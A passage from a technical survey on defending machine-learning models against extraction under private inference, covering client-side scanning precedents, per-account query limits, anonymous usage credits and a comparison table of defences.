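Similar arguments arose over proposals to scan messages and photographs on people's phones. In August 2021, Apple announced a program that would compare customers' photographs with known child-abuse images before the photographs were uploaded to its servers. Within weeks, outsiders had copied the matching function from Apple's software and made harmless pictures that it wrongly matched. Apple dropped the plan the following year. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2021) argues that scanning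 on the device lets adversaries study the scanner, and that its operator can later extend it to other content.

Both arguments also apply here. Someone trying to copy a neural network is likely to have the skills to reverse-engineer a detector, and an update could make the detector look for tumours instead of odd pixels. The argument about mass surveillance applies less, since a hospital can read the contract and choose another supplier, which is often harder for a phone's owner.

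A detector could borrow the threshold from Apple's design, which would have hidden individual matches from Apple's servers until an account had about 30 of them. The detector would then reveal one verdict per account and keep an occasional unusual scan private. It would still depend on a program that the client can tamper with.

An ordinary gateway run by the hospital's own security staff can stop an employee or a compromised computer from copying the model, but it cannot stop the hospital itself.

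### Limits on accounts, payment and volume

Limits based on accounts, payment and query volume are already in commercial use and work unchanged with private inference. They still reveal a little about the client, since the timing and number of queries could show that an emergency department had a busy night.

Kanpak and colleagues allow each organisation a fixed number of queries, based on how many are needed to copy the model. Organisations that collude can pool their allowances, so nine together have nine times as many queries as one.

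Some proposals would also hide which account sent a query. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes that customers of language models deposit money once and then send requests that the provider can't link to them. According to *PrivateX402*, each request carries a proof that the customer is still within the deposit and a code that exposes anyone who exceeds the rate limit. A draft from the IRTF (2025), an internet research body, describes tokens with a similar purpose. A customer can spend part of a token's credit and receive anonymous change, and the issuer can't connect any of the payments.

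A provider could still cap extraction by limiting how many credits each customer buys, but it could no longer group accounts by shared payment details and synchronised requests, as Anthropic did. In a reply to Crapis and Buterin, omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, points out that the length of an answer and the time it takes reveal something about each request. A provider might use these measurements to recover some of the lost information and find an extraction campaign, but they would also weaken honest customers' anonymity.

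### How far each option has got

Only the label-only version of *HE-OFT* comes with measurements of both its cost under encryption and the extra queries that a copy requires.

| Option | What the provider learns about the query | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Modified network | Nothing | Built and tested, but on unencrypted services |
| Label-only answers | Nothing | Built and measured under encryption |
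| Noise on encrypted scores | Nothing | Built, but tested against altered images, not extraction |
| Detector under encryption | Nothing, or one bit per verdict | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the query | That it obeys the rule | Used for other tasks, a proposal here |
| SONNI's hidden test values | Nothing directly | Analysed mathematically, and aimed at a dishonest server |
| Detector in trusted hardware | Whatever the program reports | Built, with delays measured but not detection of extraction |
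| Detector on the client's machine, without an enclave | Whatever the program reports | Proposal |
| Limits on accounts and volume | Nothing about its content | In commercial use |
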